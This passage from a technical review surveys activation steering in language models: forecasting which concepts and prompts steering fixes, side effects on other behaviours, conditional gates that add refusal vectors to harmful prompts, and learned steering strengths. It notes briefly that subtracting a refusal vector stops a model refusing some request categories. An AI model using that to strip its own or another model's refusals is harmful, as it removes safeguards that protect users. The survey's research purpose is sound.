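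Both runs process identical text, so any difference between their activations comes from the vector.

The main measure is macro-F1, the equally weighted average of the F1 scores for the three classes. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of predictions of a class that are right) and recall (the share of the class's members that the predictor finds). For mean-difference vectors, SteerBoost scored about 0.80 on new prompts for concepts it had seen in training. On 30 new concepts, it scored 0.69 to 0.72, depending on the model. A version that used only the comparisons of activations at individual tokens and layers scored about the same on new concepts, 0.71 to 0.72.

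SteerBoost correctly identified 87 to 93% of over-steered responses and 68 to 77% of under-steered ones, but it misclassified 20 to 37% of successes as under-steered. Switching steering off whenever it predicts failure would therefore discard many successes.

Prediction is more useful for choosing a steering strength. Fan and colleagues ranked 45 strengths for each prompt by predicted success, generated full responses for up to 20 of them, and stopped at the first success. This achieved about 98% of the success rate of trying every strength and generated about 11% as many tokens. A language model still had to judge each full response.

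SteerBoost can't predict failure from the prompt alone, because its features come from a run that is already steered. To withhold steering, a system would have to discard the first six tokens and start again.

Its classes also don't distinguish reversal from other failures. A response is under-steered if the concept is missing, whether the vector was too weak, had no effect or pushed the model the wrong way. ASTEER also leaves out prompts where the concept was already present without steering, which are the only ones where steering could have removed it. Training the same classifier on the sign of the measured effect would address this, but would need an outcome with more than three levels or prompts where the concept is already present.

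### Predicting which concepts can be steered

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, predicts whether steering will succeed for a whole concept without doing any steering. The Linear Accessibility Profile uses the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to activations from earlier layers. Its main measure, A_lin, is the share of prompts for which the lens gives the correct next token at a given layer. For example, if the lens turns the layer-20 activation for "Paris is the capital of" into "France", that prompt counts as correct at layer 20.

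Billa built 25 families of prompts, each with two possible answers, such as Europe or Asia, and analysed 23 or 24 of them in each of five models. In every model, the peak value of A_lin across layers had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest increase in the target answer's probability under steering.

Part of this correlation comes from families where both numbers are close to zero. On Gemma-2-2B, half of the 24 families had a peak below 0.1, and steering hardly affected them. Among families above 0.1, the correlation was 0.52 on Gemma and 0.50 on Pythia-2.8B, but 0.84 to 0.93 on the other three models. Each of these correlations is based on 9 to 14 families. So the measure seems good for ruling out concepts that a mean difference can't steer, but how well it ranks the rest depends on the model.

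The measure probably works because a vector added in a late layer passes almost directly to the output. If the output step turns the vector into a high score for the target token, steering raises that token's probability. A probe can't replace this measure. Billa's logistic regression probe classified prompts with over 93% accuracy at every layer of Gemma, yet steering at early layers had no effect. The measure is less obviously suited to behaviours such as sycophancy, which no single token expresses.

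### Why individual prompts fail

A_lin gives one number per concept and layer, so it doesn't show which prompts will fail. To study those, Billa recorded five features of each failed prompt and ran k-means on them. Four types of failure emerged, with shares that varied across three families:

| Type | Share of failures | Main sign |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong direction | 30–90% | The activation projects negatively onto the steering vector |
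| Indistinguishable from success | 10–35% | The features match those of successes, and the correct token ranks second to fifth |
| Chaotic | 10–27% | Small random changes to the activation have large effects |
| Low engagement | About 10% | The projection and the sensitivity to changes are both very low |

Billa attributes the wrong-direction type to missing knowledge. The model doesn't encode the concept for that prompt, on this view, so steering has no representation of it to act on. Consistent with this, A_lin was between 0.47 and 0.95 on prompts that Gemma answered correctly, and at most 0.17 on prompts it answered wrongly.

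But a negative projection is weak evidence of missing knowledge, because of how Billa constructs and uses the vector. It is d = μ_target − μ_other, where μ_target is the mean activation for prompts whose answer is the target and μ_other is the mean for the rest. Billa then adds it to the *other* prompts. If the two means have the same length, then

μ_other · d = −½‖d‖²

so the average prompt that receives the vector has a negative projection before steering starts. In the family of sequences, the target is "November", and one of the other prompts is "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday,". A model that knows the next word is "Thursday" should have an activation on the negative side. Steering may fail to produce "November" precisely because the model knows the right answer. Missing knowledge is a more natural explanation for failed prompts whose correct answer is the target.

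A negative projection doesn't establish the alternative either, that the vector suits only some inputs. The effect of a small push depends on the outcome's gradient, not on where the activation lies, so an input can have a negative projection and still respond well.

Three measurements would help decide between these explanations. If the model answers a failed prompt correctly without steering, it doesn't lack the knowledge. If steering has a positive but small effect on that prompt, the vector was too weak, and if the effect is negative, the prompt is a reversed input. If a vector computed from similar prompts works where the original failed, the original suited only some inputs. It would also help to measure how many successes have a negative projection. Between 30 and 90% of failures do, but this doesn't help predict failure if the share among successes is just as high.

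The four types may not be distinct. Their silhouette scores ranged from 0.32 to 0.59. Points spread evenly along a line have no natural clusters, yet splitting them in half gives a higher score.

### Forecasting side effects on other behaviours

A steering vector can change its target behaviour as intended but also have an unwanted effect on another behaviour. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* found statistically significant effects in 33 to 50% of the pairs of behaviours it tested, or 22 to 33 side effects per vector. The effects often aren't the same both ways. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Of the pairs with significant effects both ways, 18 to 26% had opposite signs.

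Cosine similarity can't predict such pairs, because it is the same in both directions. It explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects, even in its best variant. The paper's own forecast is

(Wv) · r

where v is the steering vector, W is a linear map that predicts a later layer's activation from the steered layer's, and r is a probe for the other behaviour. Both W and r come from unsteered text. Among the largest tenth of forecasts, the sign was right 68 to 78% of the time, compared with 50 to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. For the size of a side effect, a simpler guide worked better: the average effect that other vectors had on the same behaviour.

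The forecast doesn't depend on the input's activation, so it is the same for every input, and a developer can use it only to decide which side effects to test for.

### Yes-or-no gates

The simplest way to steer selectively is to add the vector only when the input meets a condition. In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) do this with a second vector, the condition vector. To detect harmful requests, they compute it as the first principal component of activations from harmful and harmless prompts. For each new prompt, they measure the cosine similarity between the prompt's activation and its projection onto the condition vector. If this value is on the chosen side of a threshold, they add a refusal vector. They choose the layer, the threshold and which side of it triggers steering by searching for the combination that best separates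 harmful from harmless training prompts.

On 450 new harmful prompts, the refusal rate rose from 46% to 91% in Qwen 1.5 Chat, from 53% to 86% in OLMo and from 19% to 83% in Hermes 2 Pro. On 500 harmless prompts, it rose by at most 2.2 percentage points.

*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compares gated steering with steering every prompt. It raises one sparse autoencoder feature to a fixed value, either always or only when a classifier labels the prompt unsafe:

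| | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | General knowledge (MMLU) | School maths (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 58% | 6% | 69% | 83% |
| Always | 96% | 68% | 36% | 36% |
| Only if classified unsafe | 86% | 9% | 66% | 85% |

The gate kept about 73% of the gain in refusals of unsafe prompts and removed nearly all of the damage elsewhere.

A gate can also fail badly on inputs unlike its training prompts. When *AlphaSteer* (2025) applied Lee and colleagues' method to maths problems, accuracy fell to 0% in every model tested. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, most of the problems were on the side of the threshold that triggers refusal. The rule for that model was to refuse when similarity to the condition vector was *low*. This may explain the failure, because in thousands of dimensions an unfamiliar activation is likely to be nearly at right angles to that vector and so have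 low similarity to it.

This kind of similarity also makes reversed inputs harder to find, because an activation h and its opposite, −h, are equally similar to their own projections. The gate therefore can't distinguish the two sides of the condition vector.

### Strength that depends on the activation

A gate with one fixed strength may still push some inputs too little and others too far. Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues (2025), in *To Steer or Not to Steer?*, let the strength vary with the activation in a method called MERA. They train a linear probe w to predict the model's error, and choose a threshold c. If w·h is at most c, they leave the activation alone. Otherwise they add

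((c − w·h) / ‖w‖²) w

which is the shortest push that brings the predicted error down to c. If w has length 1 and c is 0.4, an activation with a predicted error of 0.5 moves by 0.1, and one with a predicted error of 0.9 moves by 0.5.

They choose c on separate calibration examples. A threshold qualifies only if it improves accuracy by more than

√(log(2K/δ) / 2N)

where K is the number of thresholds tried, N is the number of examples and δ is the accepted risk of error. If none qualifies, they don't steer on that task. With 10 thresholds, 250 examples and a risk of 1%, the required improvement is about 12 percentage points. The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality for quantities with a range of 1. Steering can change the correctness of an answer by −1, 0 or 1, a range of 2, for which the inequality requires twice that margin.

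The guarantee covers average accuracy, so a threshold that corrects 60 of 250 answers and makes 20 correct ones wrong would pass the 12-point test, even though a quarter of those changes are harmful. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) says that MERA is mainly designed for tasks with labelled answers and doesn't directly address open-ended text.

In *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026) learn the steering strength separately from the steering vector. At each layer, a logistic regression classifier distinguishes text that needs steering, such as toxic sentences, from neutral control text. Its output, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies the change that steering makes to each token's activation. They train each classifier on 32 sentences of each kind, after reducing the activations to five principal components to limit overfitting.

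The table gives the toxicity of each model's responses as a percentage. For each method, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues considered only settings that kept two measures of general ability close to their original values, and chose the one with the lowest toxicity.

| Method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
| Mean difference, fixed strength | 13.7 | 4.5 | 14.2 |
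| Yes-or-no gate (Lee and colleagues) | 11.5 | 14.1 | 11.1 |
| MERA | 13.2 | 4.6 | 15.3 |
| Mean difference, learned scaling | 8.6 | 3.5 | 9.8 |

Learned scaling reduced toxicity by a further 23 to 37% compared with the same vector at a fixed strength. This is the cleanest comparison in the table because the other two methods also use different vectors. But the fixed mean difference did far better than the yes-or-no gate on Gemma and slightly better than MERA on two of the three models, so selective steering isn't always better.

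All three methods predict whether an input needs steering. MERA also measures how steering changes accuracy, but only to choose a threshold for the whole task, so none of the three learns which inputs respond badly to the vector. For example, if the vector makes a toxic passage more toxic, the classifier in learned scaling will still apply it at nearly full strength.

### When predicted errors make a good gate

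Steering only where the unsteered model is likely to fail can protect answers that are already right. Dong, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons*, steer a small set of neurons in Qwen3-1.7B only when a classifier predicts a wrong answer. The classifier ranks a random failure above a random success 83% of the time. On problems from the AIME mathematics competition, accuracy was:

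| | No steering | Always steering | Steering on predicted failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.8% | 56.5% | 60.9% |
| AIME 2025 | 40.9% | 45.5% | 54.5% |

These percentages correspond to 23 and 22 problems, so the gate's advantage over always steering is one problem in 2024 and two in 2025.

Predicting errors doesn't help if the vector can't correct them. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied medical questions that Llama-3.1-8B usually answers correctly but sometimes gets wrong after long reasoning. A probe distinguished these errors from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always guessing the more common type. The 29 steering configurations tested left accuracy almost unchanged, and the correlation between the probe's confidence and the steering effect on individual questions was −0.002. Because steering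 had so little effect overall, its effect may have varied too little between questions for the probe to predict, so this result doesn't show that steering effects are unpredictable in general.

Liu found such predictions more useful for withholding unreliable answers. A probe for correctness ranked a random right answer above a random wrong one 61% of the time on the test set, better than five standard measures of uncertainty. Deciding when to withhold a steering vector is a different problem because it requires predicting the vector's effect, not just whether the answer will be right.

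Sadeghi and Becker show a useful way to test a gate. They steered three models towards saying "unknown" on factual questions, either always or only when a probe indicated that the model couldn't reach the answer. They then chose the strength of the ungated steering so that both versions did equal damage to correct answers. On questions the models had got wrong with low confidence, "unknown" responses rose by 29 points with the gate and 25 without it in Llama, 25 and 12 in Qwen, and 17 and 15 in Gemma. The gate clearly helped in Qwen, but in the other two models weaker ungated steering achieved most of the same gain.

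### What to do with an input predicted to reverse

When a vector is predicted to have the opposite effect on an input, a system can withhold it, change its strength, flip its sign or use another vector. The toy dataset shows how these choices differ. Suppose the usual vector, (1, 0), has an effect of 2 on the seven examples and −1 on the three. A predictor flags inputs as members of the three, but sometimes flags one of the seven by mistake.

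| Response to a flagged input | Effect if correctly flagged | Effect if wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Steer as usual | −1 | 2 |
| Halve the strength | −0.5 | 1 |
| Don't steer | 0 | 0 |
| Flip the sign | 1 | −2 |
| Use the three's own vector | 2.24 | −0.89 |

On average, leaving flagged inputs unsteered beats steering them as usual only if more than two thirds of them belong to the three. Flipping the sign beats not steering above the same threshold, but it steers every wrongly flagged input in the wrong direction. The three's own vector is the best choice once about 47% of flags are correct, but it is the hardest to obtain because it requires enough examples of a group that researchers may not have identified.

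When predictions of whether steering will help an input are uncertain, not steering is the safest choice, because a mistake only means missing an improvement. Running each validation input with and without the vector is enough to count both the reversals that not steering prevents and the improvements it misses.

**Lowering the strength** helps if the vector points the right way but goes too far. If the effect is linear and negative, a lower strength reduces the harm but never produces a benefit, and a higher strength increases the harm. Running flagged inputs at a few lower strengths shows which case applies.

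**Flipping the sign** works only if the harm comes mainly from the vector's direction. Suppose steering has an effect of −1, of which −0.4 depends on the direction and −0.6 is disruption that either sign would cause. Flipping the vector gives 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, which is still worse than not steering, so the flipped vector's effect has to be measured directly. Lee and colleagues subtract their refusal vector to stop a model refusing certain categories of request, but because their aim is to reduce refusal, this isn't evidence that flipping corrects inputs on which adding the vector backfires.

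**Using another vector** requires testing each candidate on the inputs the predictor actually assigns to it, including the wrongly assigned ones.

Whichever response they choose, researchers should compare the complete system, including its prediction errors, with a fixed vector and with no steering on the same new inputs. A useful control is a gate that withholds steering from the same number of randomly chosen inputs, because steering fewer inputs reduces side effects however those inputs are chosen. The test should also include ordinary tasks not used to train the gate, such as the maths problems on which Lee and colleagues' gate failed.
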